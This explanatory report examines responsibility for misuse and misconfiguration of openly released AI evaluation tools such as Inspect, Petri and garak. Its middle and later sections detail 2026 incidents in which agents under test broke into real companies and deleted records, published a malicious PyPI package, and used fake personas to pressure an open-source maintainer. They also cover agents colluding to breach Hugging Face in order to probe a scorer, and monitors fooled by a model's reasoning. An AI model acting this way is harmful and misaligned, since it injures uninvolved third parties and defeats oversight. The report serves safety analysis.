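# Responsibility for misuse of openly released AI evaluation and safety tools

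## What these tools are and who stands between publication and harm

An AI evaluation tool is software that runs an AI model through tests and records or scores what it does. Government institutes, AI companies and nonprofits publish many such tools for free so that others can test models without building their own. Responsibility for misuse concerns who is accountable for the harm when someone outside the publishing team sets up a tool wrongly or uses it to attack. The stakes are low when a model only answers written questions, but higher when the test involves an AI agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a command line and using each result to choose the next step. In several incidents in 2026, many of them in private or government test environments, agents under test acted on real computer systems.

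### One run from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute first published Inspect, a test framework, in May 2024. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, defines a framework as a set of software libraries for querying models, giving agents tools, handling errors and logging results. One of the worked examples in Inspect's documentation is a capture-the-flag challenge, a standard exercise in hacking competitions in which the player has to find a short string of text, the flag, hidden on a computer.

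The operator is the person or organisation that installs and configures the tool and runs the test. Installing Inspect takes one command. The operator then picks a task, which bundles a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset here is a list of challenges, each with a prompt, some files to copy onto the test machine and the correct flag. The solver is the procedure that produces an answer, and the scorer grades it. The operator also names a model and supplies an API key, the credential that ties each request to a customer account. Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers and to models running on the operator's own hardware.

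When the run starts, Inspect sends the model the prompt and a list of the tools it may call, here one for shell commands and one for Python code. The model cannot execute anything itself. It returns text, some of which may be a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. Inspect carries out the command and sends the output back as the next message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, which in the tutorial version is three attempts and thirty messages. An operator can also set a policy for approving tool calls before Inspect executes them.

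The scorer then checks only whether the flag appears in the submitted answer. A run in which the agent found the flag by alarming means gets the same score as a clean one, and only the log, the full record of messages and commands, shows the difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* saves the log in a folder on the operator's own computer by default, according to the tool's home page. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep complete logs, including the model's interactions with its environment, along with the exact version of the code and every relevant setting.

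The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what the model can reach. Here it is a Docker container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like a separate Linux machine. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may call, how hard it is to break out onto the host computer, and which networks the model can reach. A sandbox that is strong on one of these axes may be weak on another.

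It also confines only the work that an Inspect tool sends into it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* documentation, the tool's own code runs in the main evaluation program, outside the container. A web-search tool therefore reaches the internet even when the container has no network connection. A test described as sandboxed may have run only some of its commands inside the container.

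### Benchmarks, auditors and red-teaming tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. SimpleQA, a typical benchmark, consists of short factual questions. Inspect sends each question to the model, and a grading model compares the reply with the reference answer. The model has no tools or sandbox, and it is hard to see how the test could harm a stranger. Other benchmarks, however, consist of capture-the-flag challenges and give the model a shell.

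Often one group writes a benchmark and another publishes the framework that runs it. Inspect Evals, a companion collection to the Inspect framework, used to take contributed tests into its own code. *About the Register*, published by Inspect Evals, says that since 8 May 2026 new tests stay in their authors' repositories and the project only lists them. The project reports the results of most quality checks to users, but those results do not block a listing.

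Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an automated auditor that uses a model to improvise tests instead of asking fixed questions. The operator writes a seed instruction, a paragraph describing a situation to test. From it, the auditor model invents a user, writes background instructions for the model under test (the target) and holds a conversation with it. In the current version, documented in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation runs to at most 30 turns by default, and the auditor can rewind it and try another approach when the target resists. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on up to 38 built-in dimensions, including sycophancy.

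Petri's tools are normally simulated. If the target calls a tool to send an email, the auditor makes up the result and no email is sent. The simulation has to be convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote scenarios with specific and varied names and locations, and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median 47% drop in the rate at which targets showed awareness of being tested.

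A red-teaming tool attacks a system to find its weaknesses. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes, which are prompting methods meant to make a model fail. Some are jailbreaks, which try to get it to ignore its restrictions. Others try to extract private data or plant hidden instructions in material that the model processes. Detectors then check each reply for the failure the probe was meant to cause. By default, garak runs every active probe and collects five replies to each prompt.

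Garak's developers compare it to nmap and Metasploit, two long-established programs for finding and exploiting holes in computer networks. Both are dual use, meaning they serve intruders as well as defenders. A garak user types in the target, which can be a model on a laptop or any web address that accepts requests. A prompt that breaks a company's chatbot works equally well for the company's staff and for a thief. PyRIT, a similar toolkit, is also dual use. Microsoft (2024) announced it as a tool for "security professionals and machine learning engineers". PyRIT's current release can test complete applications, including through an automated web browser, as well as bare models.

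### What "openly released" means

Anyone can read and download the code of openly released software in a public repository, and the licence lets them use and change it. TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* reports that Inspect carries the MIT licence, which permits people to copy, modify, distribute and sell the software. NVIDIA releases garak under the similarly permissive Apache licence. Nobody has to register or state a purpose before installing either.

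Publishers usually cannot see how a tool is used after it is downloaded. A package index can count downloads, but the count doesn't show who ran what against whom. Inspect, Petri and garak all keep their logs on the operator's side. Simula's *SimpleAudit*, a Norwegian auditing tool built with the country's health directorate, does not collect or transmit user data by default, according to its developers. A health authority testing a chatbot has good reason to want that, but it also means that the publisher cannot recall a copy and has no list of users to warn when a fault turns up. Maintainers mostly learn about a particular run when somebody chooses to tell them. For example, Generality Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Inspect Evals, uses the *inspect-evals 0.30.0* page to ask people who find a problem with a test to upload the logs that demonstrate it.

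Private tests can use public code. The UK AI Security Institute uses its sandboxing toolkit for its own work and has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the open version. So when a test goes wrong inside a government or company, some of its components, such as the framework, the benchmark or the sandbox settings, may be openly released while others are private.

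### Who knows what, and who controls what

Up to five parties stand between the release of a tool and the harm. The table shows who they would be in the capture-the-flag run.

| Party | In this run | Usually knows | Usually controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher: releases the tool for others to use | UK AI Security Institute | How the tool works and where it is fragile | The code, its documentation and its defaults (the settings that apply when the operator chooses nothing) |
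| Maintainer: fixes, updates and answers questions | The Institute with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | Faults that users report | Later versions and warnings |
| Operator: installs, configures and runs | Whoever typed the command | The purpose of the test, its settings and its logs | The choice of task, model, tools and sandbox, and when to stop |
| Model provider: supplies the model under test | The company behind the API | The messages that pass through its servers, and the account that sent them | The model's safeguards and the customer's access |
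| Affected third party: outside the test, but harmed by it | The owner of some other computer | Often nothing, until something breaks | Its own defences |

One organisation can fill several rows. An AI company that tests its own model with its own tool is publisher, operator and model provider. The organisation in a row can also change, as when Anthropic passed the development of Petri to Meridian Labs. Operators also vary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announces draft guidance for technical staff at AI developers, at businesses that deploy AI and at outside evaluators. Open release adds students and hobbyists to this group.

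The model provider can see much of a test, since every prompt and tool result goes through its servers, and it can cut the test off. Meridian Labs warns users of Petri that providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests. But a file listing from a real server and one that an auditor model made up are both just text, and the provider may have no good way to tell them apart. If the operator runs a downloaded model on local hardware, the company that made the model can't see the test or stop it.

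The parties also have no settled way of alerting one another. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at a 2024 workshop that a flaw in a model's API affects the developer and every business that builds on the API, and that it is unclear whom the finder should tell.

### Misconfiguration, misuse and kinds of responsibility

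A misconfiguration is a setting that lets a test do something its operator did not intend. For example, an operator can unintentionally give a test internet access in Inspect's Docker sandbox. If the operator supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that turns off the container's network. Most operators supply their own file, which replaces the generated one. Unless that file also turns off the network, Docker's default gives the container outbound internet access. The UK AI Security Institute therefore tells operators to include the line that turns it off unless the test needs a network.

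The operator may not have written the faulty setting. Inspect automatically uses any such file it finds in the task's folder, so somebody who downloads another person's test also gets that person's network settings, perhaps without opening the file. Isolation also differs between sandbox suppliers, and METR advises users of its own evaluation system to verify the isolation of some sandbox types before relying on it.

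Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool for a harmful purpose that its publisher did not intend. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) use the word similarly for AI models, which people may "deliberately" misuse to cause harm. Someone who runs garak to find a prompt that makes a shop's chatbot reveal customer records, and then collects the records, is misusing garak. The shop's security staff could run the same command and be using the tool as its developers intended. The difference is the operator's purpose, which does not appear in the code and often can't be inferred from the traffic.

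Some harms fit neither word. A bug in the published code is a defect in the tool, however carefully the operator set it up. If an operator knowingly opens the network because the test requires it and then fails to watch the run, the setting worked as intended but the operator was careless.

"Responsible" has several meanings too, and someone can easily be responsible in one sense but not another. Suppose a small firm downloads a capture-the-flag test whose configuration file lacks the line restricting network access, and the agent knocks a stranger's web server offline while searching for the flag.

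Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the outcome. The framework's release, the test author's omission of a line and the firm's decision to run the test all contributed, since the server would have stayed up if any one of them had not happened.

Moral responsibility is about blame, and it depends on what people knew, what they could have found out and what they could have done about it. An engineer who had read the warning about networks and ran the test anyway deserves more blame than a trainee nobody had told about the file.

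Legal responsibility means that a court or regulator can punish someone or order them to pay, and the rules vary by country. The firm might have to compensate the server's owner for its engineer's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.

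## How a configuration error lets a test reach real systems

Professional testers made the same kind of mistake in 2026. In July and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that agents under test had attacked, or tried to attack, people and computers with no part in the test. Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, had built some of the environments, and AISI ran the other tests itself. None of these cases involved an outsider downloading a free tool and setting it up badly, but they are good evidence of what happens when the settings are wrong, because anyone who puts an agent through a hacking exercise has to choose much the same ones.

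### The settings that confine a test

Network access matters most, because it determines whether an agent's attack on a stranger's server gets through or fails with an error message. Evaluators sometimes allow access anyway because real attackers use the internet and, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, some scenarios lose their realism without it. Closing the outside connection also doesn't limit what agents can reach inside the test environment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructs the first step of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In the reconstruction, one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough to start agents coordinating on it.

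Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder rights on a system. An agent can use any it finds, even if the operator did not intend it to. Anthropic found that in one of the Irregular tests, the model reached the real internet with credentials it had discovered during the task. According to OpenAI (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Attackers also steal credentials. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit.

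Hacking exercises usually feature an invented company, whose name is part of the test's configuration. If the name matches a registered domain and the test network is open to the internet, the agent has two possible targets, the simulated company and the real domain, and the real one may be easier to reach. Checking the name once is not enough, because anyone can register the domain later.

The operator also has to tell the agent its scope, meaning which systems it may attack. The operator can describe the environment ("You do not have internet access") or give an order ("You should not access the internet"). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends the order, which still applies if the network setting is wrong. The description would then be false, and an agent that accepted it would have grounds to treat every system it reached as part of the exercise.

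How well does an order work? In September Anthropic published a test of this. Its researchers replayed parts of a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's models, was attacking real systems, and they inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of the replays. With one more turn of its own work in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three more turns in 40%. Without the message it never stopped. The runs in question lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so a single instruction at the top is probably a weak restraint by the end. (The researchers inserted their reminders when an attack was already under way, though. An order at the outset, before anything has gone wrong, might hold better.)

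AI companies ship their strongest models with classifiers, programs that screen inputs and outputs and block, for example, the writing of malware. Evaluators run a model without classifiers when they want to know the worst it could do, because blocking hides much of its ability. The classifiers were deliberately off in all the incidents below, but the models kept their built-in safety training. Anthropic later checked its three main incidents against the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, and found that those classifiers would have blocked all three.

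Live monitoring is the last chance to stop a run that has gone wrong, but it is difficult because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the things a model is meant to do in such a test. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. When Anthropic ran several monitors over its own incidents, the ones that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written that the environment was simulated and they treated that claim as true.

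The two sets of tests failed in different places:

| Setting | Irregular's environments | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Credentials | In one test, some led to the real internet | Agents opened outside accounts and left access to them for other agents |
| Target names | One matched a real domain | An agent took an unrelated public project for part of the task |
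| Scope | Prompts stated that there was no internet and set no limits on where to look | Prompts named the networks to attack and some to leave alone, with no rules for using the internet |
| Model safeguards | Classifiers off on purpose | Classifiers off on purpose |
| Live monitoring | Mostly reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring, not built for the test |

### Irregular's environments

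OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own past cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into real systems in six of them. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents, the earliest from April. The company notified the three organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

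All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environments. A coincidence of names explains four of them. Irregular had designed a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee access a company's production database, and its engineers invented the company's name. They normally check that such a name is free, but this time the check missed a little-known real domain with that name. The instructions gave the model the target's name and the internal addresses of the simulated machines, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed within those addresses.

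In those four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found that a real company with the same name was reachable over the internet, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's later analysis, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be a permitted target.

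In the fictional company's files, Mythos 5 found instructions for new staff to install a software package that did not exist. So it published a malicious package of that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's live database. The firm's name appeared nowhere in the test scenario, so a check on target names would not have protected it.

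In the remaining run, an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the system was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic was at first somewhat encouraged by this. But when its researchers replayed the run from various points, the model kept attacking in most replays, and they now think the original outcome may have been luck.

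The July count was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review independently, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. In one of the missed runs, dating from January 2026, an early Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into a real system, which made a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude read more closely. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents occurred in seven runs, all in environments from the same partner.

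The size of the second search makes its total more believable than the first total. But it still counts only what one company's software detected in that company's files, and the July search had also seemed thorough.

OpenAI had been a customer for the same exercise. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI published its account on August 4. As before, the models' prompt ruled out internet access, a misconfiguration provided it anyway, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model got into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them on the same site. OpenAI stressed that this took no sophisticated escape. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

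The OpenAI case was not a separate configuration failure. Irregular writes that every disclosure after July 30 concerns the same underlying issue, which involved "a few" of its customers and began in a single scenario. The claim of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario in each of its three July incidents. Irregular may mean only the case of the matching name, which is the one it discusses at length. The companies agree on that case. One faulty environment, shared among several customers, sent different companies' models to the same stranger's website.

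### The UK tests

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in a total of 122 runs, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break through them, but nothing restricted the agents' access to the internet. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who read AISI's technical report, was surprised that the network had no restrictions at all. Since the classifiers were off as well, he thought the result "entirely unsurprising".

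AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Two of the actions came from one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, which went outside those limits in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. AISI warns against treating the 19 actions as separate incidents, because most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

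That agent searched the public internet for software related to the range, looking for a way in. It settled on an open-source project unrelated to the test and spent many hours trying to get malicious code accepted there. It invented several people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused. A diagram in the technical report, which Willison reproduces, traces the episode over 34.5 hours. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of July 28, when it flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

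AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

The open network also let test runs affect one another. Evaluators treat runs as independent, with each agent starting afresh. But in this case one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. When runs share the internet, a fault in one can spread to the next. Scores also become harder to interpret, because a later agent's score may partly reflect an earlier agent's work.

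This was only partly a misconfiguration, because AISI intended the agents to have internet access but failed to say what it was for. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but it did not say how to use the internet. AISI explains that explicit prohibitions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that the technical report lists this omission among five possible contributing factors.

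The prompt in some runs also contained an error that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), from the technology news site XenoSpectrum, reports that the instructions prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 received such instructions in 10 runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. An agent in that position can give up or break a rule, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But AISI also saw agents overstep in runs where the instructions were complete, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour.

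Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while Irregular's figure is fewer than one in 10,000. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted any action outside the limits, including failed ones, while Anthropic and Irregular counted attacks that had some success. The tasks and the mix of models also differed. Counting differences alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and a deliberately open network and a task that some agents had reason to think impossible probably contributed. METR, by contrast, wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

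### Who accepted which share of the blame

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 30, 2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the environment online. Axios corrected the story to include this explanation and to clarify that the models had not "escaped". In the reply Axios printed, Irregular's spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed the explanation, but thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency" and mentioned a continuing investigation.

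The companies' accounts of the misunderstanding partly agree. Anthropic's prompt described a sealed environment, but Irregular's environment had internet access. Irregular later wrote that this access "was unintentionally made available", without saying by whom, and listed clearer communication about the set-up among its lessons. Anthropic wrote that neither company knew of the open connection until late July, that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped, and that both could have read the transcripts and network logs more carefully. Neither account makes clear whose job it was to check that the prompt matched the network, which is the most important missing fact for dividing responsibility.

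Irregular accepts responsibility most directly for the matching name, which it calls "human oversight". It is more guarded about the rest, noting that the models went after the real domain without being instructed to, that the industry's tools for monitoring logs are inadequate, and that the site they broke into lacked several common security practices. Irregular gives the last point as a reason not to be impressed by the models' skill, but the site's owner might read it as blame.

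Over six weeks, Anthropic changed its position on what caused the incidents. In a July post, it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a generous approach but not an admission of sole fault, since Anthropic said in the same sentence that many factors contributed. It also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable in mistaking real systems for simulated ones. By August 31, in its account of security improvements, Anthropic blamed both operational security and the models' conduct.

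It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

In September Anthropic withdrew its more lenient judgement of the models, because further tests had undermined its inference from what Claude wrote to what Claude believed. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run in isolation, and the copies labelled 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so but barely changed what it did. It gave up its original route only when researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning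 and recklessness. It also maintains that none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The two findings are compatible, because the harm required both an open network and a model willing to use it.

OpenAI conceded less, attributing the incidents to testing configurations and controls in combination with more capable models. It said its model in the Irregular case had mistaken a real site for part of the simulation. It promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers, which accepts a duty for future tests, but it did not define its share of responsibility for the past incidents.

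AISI ran the evaluation and wrote the faulty prompts itself, with no partner to share the blame. In its *Incident Report*, it acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In October, AISI (2026) added that alignment failures had contributed, but insisted that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

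In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the model's role by recreating the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers, so using another company's model would not have removed the problem.

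Someone has to be held responsible for a model's conduct, since a model cannot compensate anyone or answer to a court. The company that trained the model is the obvious candidate, but an evaluator who asks for the safeguards to be off also takes on some of the risk that the model will behave badly, because the evaluation is meant to find out whether it can do dangerous things.

Newer models may behave better, but there is disagreement about how far operators can rely on that. In Anthropic's simulated version of a capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic and AISI also both saw improvement in their October studies of the UK incident. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed,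 while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is why they were cautious, the improvement could disappear in a live environment that they take to be real.

### What carries over to openly released tools

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular do not name any openly released software in their accounts of the Irregular incidents. Anthropic mentions benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym as part of its wider testing but does not connect them to the break-ins. AISI's *Incident Report* does not name the software that ran its tests. It may have been Inspect, but that is a guess. Even if it was Inspect, the decisions that mattered, to use an open network and an incomplete prompt, were AISI's own.

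The operator of an open tool also makes those decisions, and one whose configuration file leaves out Inspect's network restriction could repeat Irregular's mistake. Faults in a published test also spread further than faults in a contractor's test. Irregular could disable its scenario for every customer at once, but if a downloadable benchmark uses a company name that somebody later registers, copies with the old name stay in circulation.

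Tools that simulate everything avoid most of this risk. A realistic company name in a Petri scenario normally doesn't connect the test to any real system. AISI has built its own test on Petri, unconnected with the July incident, in which a simulated coding agent works inside an AI company. The risk returns when an operator replaces the simulated tools with real ones and keeps the realistic names.

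An outsider who uses a publicly available commercial model has an advantage over Irregular and AISI because the model's classifiers are normally on. A downloaded model run on local hardware lacks that protection. Small operators also start far fewer runs, so any one of them is less likely to have a rare accident. But Anthropic learned of its incidents by searching 141,006 transcripts, after two of the victims had noticed nothing, and AISI had a security team watching its network. A student who leaves a test running over a weekend may have no security team and never search the transcripts. If the agent breaks into a stranger's server, the only record may be a log file that nobody opens.

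## When outsiders run a published benchmark or audit

In the Irregular and AISI incidents, the people who built a test either ran it themselves or knew who was running it. People who publish a benchmark often don't know who is running it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that academics had designed and presented two months earlier.

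### ExploitGym and the Hugging Face breach

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Nine of the 16 authors work at universities or a Max Planck institute, and the other seven at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A note in the paper credits the academics with the design and methods. The companies' staff gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments. Two of the co-authors were OpenAI researchers, so OpenAI was familiar with the benchmark.

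Each of the 898 tasks starts from a real flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel or the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit, an attack that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. To prove success, it submits a flag that it cannot read by legitimate means. A second agent, the judge, then reviews the record of the run and decides whether the first agent used the intended flaw or took a shortcut.

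Wang and colleagues distribute the code on GitHub. According to Huang, who explains the benchmark in the newsletter *Agentic AI*, version 1.0 includes 869 of the 898 tasks. The Hugging Face breach therefore involved an openly released benchmark, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ran the public version or its own adaptation.

Wang and colleagues package every task in containers, mainly so that results are consistent and others can reproduce them. The agent works in one container and attacks a program in another, which holds the flag. This protects the score by keeping the flag from the agent until its attack succeeds. Keeping the agent off the internet is a separate matter, and the paper's main text has no rules for operators on it. Details of the experiment environment are left to an appendix. OpenAI's environment gave the models no direct internet access, according to *Recent AI Evaluation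 Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (Robinson, 2026).

The benchmark's published results did contain one useful warning for operators, which was that agents often reached the flag by a route nobody had planned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120, and Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended flaw for 157. Sometimes an agent decided that the flaw it had been given was useless and looked for another. Finding a second flaw in the test program is very different from attacking another company, but OpenAI had reason to expect its agents to be both skilled and opportunistic. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already pointed to models capable of such an attack.

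OpenAI launched the runs from July 7. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. (The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. Their account is a better guide to the agents' motives than to the company's conduct.)

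Early coverage described the attack as an attempt to cheat. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and obtained information there that raised their scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to find a set of answers. This fits ExploitGym's design, since not every task has a known working exploit and a complete answer key may not exist.

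The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had captured the flag in the intended way. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes the intrusion as reconnaissance on a check that OpenAI never ran. That check sounds very much like the judge in the published benchmark. If so, a feature that the benchmark's developers added to catch shortcuts may have helped to motivate the attack, even though OpenAI left it out. It would be harsh to blame the developers, because checking for shortcuts is good practice and they had no say in how OpenAI scored its runs.

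It is also unclear whether this was a test. In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), Willison notes that OpenAI's timeline begins with a training run on May 7 and mentions a "reward signal", which is a feature of training. He suspects that training explains both the agents' lack of restraint and the lax monitoring, since a company training a model presumably sets it thousands of tasks in parallel. Wijk and colleagues treat the training incidents as earlier events and date the Hugging Face incident from the ExploitGym runs in July. If operators also train on a benchmark's tasks, an author who expects a few hundred careful test runs may badly underestimate the scale.

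### What OpenAI accepted

Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher and one of ExploitGym's authors, spoke publicly about the incident at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. He and a colleague, Michael Dalton, presented the company's account, so he was speaking for the operator. The academic authors appear to have made no public statement.

OpenAI said that it had enabled neither internet access nor communication between agents, and that the agents had exploited its research infrastructure to get both. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company promised to restrict internet access, build more isolated sandboxes, invest in monitoring the models' written reasoning and tighten its incident response plan. These measures all concern OpenAI's own systems and staff. By promising them, the company accepted in practice that containment and monitoring were its job, and it does not seem to have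 asked for any changes to ExploitGym.

An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the company carefully monitors agents working internally on its Codex platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. This gap is probably the most damaging detail for OpenAI, and no benchmark author could have known about it or fixed it. In the company's defence, the employee said that nobody can patch every hole a creative AI might find. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, pointed out that these plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

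Commentators disagree about how avoidable the breach was. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the recent testing failures at AI companies to faulty environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. Robinson objects to treating the incidents as "one escape repeated four times", and classes OpenAI's case as a containment failure in which the models used a previously unknown flaw. If Robinson is right, OpenAI could not have patched the flaw beforehand, but it could have watched the runs, so the operator was at fault on either view.

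OpenAI would have learned nothing new from a prominent warning to cut the agents off from the internet, but the same warning might prevent an incident at an operator without a security team. Such an operator would at least have some protection from the model provider's filters. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through programmes that switch these filters off for approved researchers. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped the agent before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. A student with an ordinary account is therefore unlikely to get far with ExploitGym, but an operator approved to work without the filters might.

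### An alignment evaluation that reached Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was affected as a third party in October 2026. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events "involving Trajectory Labs, PBC" (a public benefit corporation). Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Epoch AI says the events were part of an alignment evaluation by an outside organisation.

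Epoch AI's summary of the events does not name the software, the model or the person who configured the test. The word "involving" leaves unclear whether Trajectory Labs designed the evaluation, ran it or both. Neither the company nor the developer of the tool used in the test appears to have published an account. The tool may have been open, private or a mixture, so the case is not evidence about openly released tools.

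It does show that the danger extends beyond hacking exercises. An operator setting up an alignment test may not think to take the precautions they would for a capture-the-flag challenge, where they know the agent will attack something. The agents must also have had some real tools, because a Petri audit with the usual simulated tools could not have reached Epoch AI's site.

### Questions that send agents to live websites

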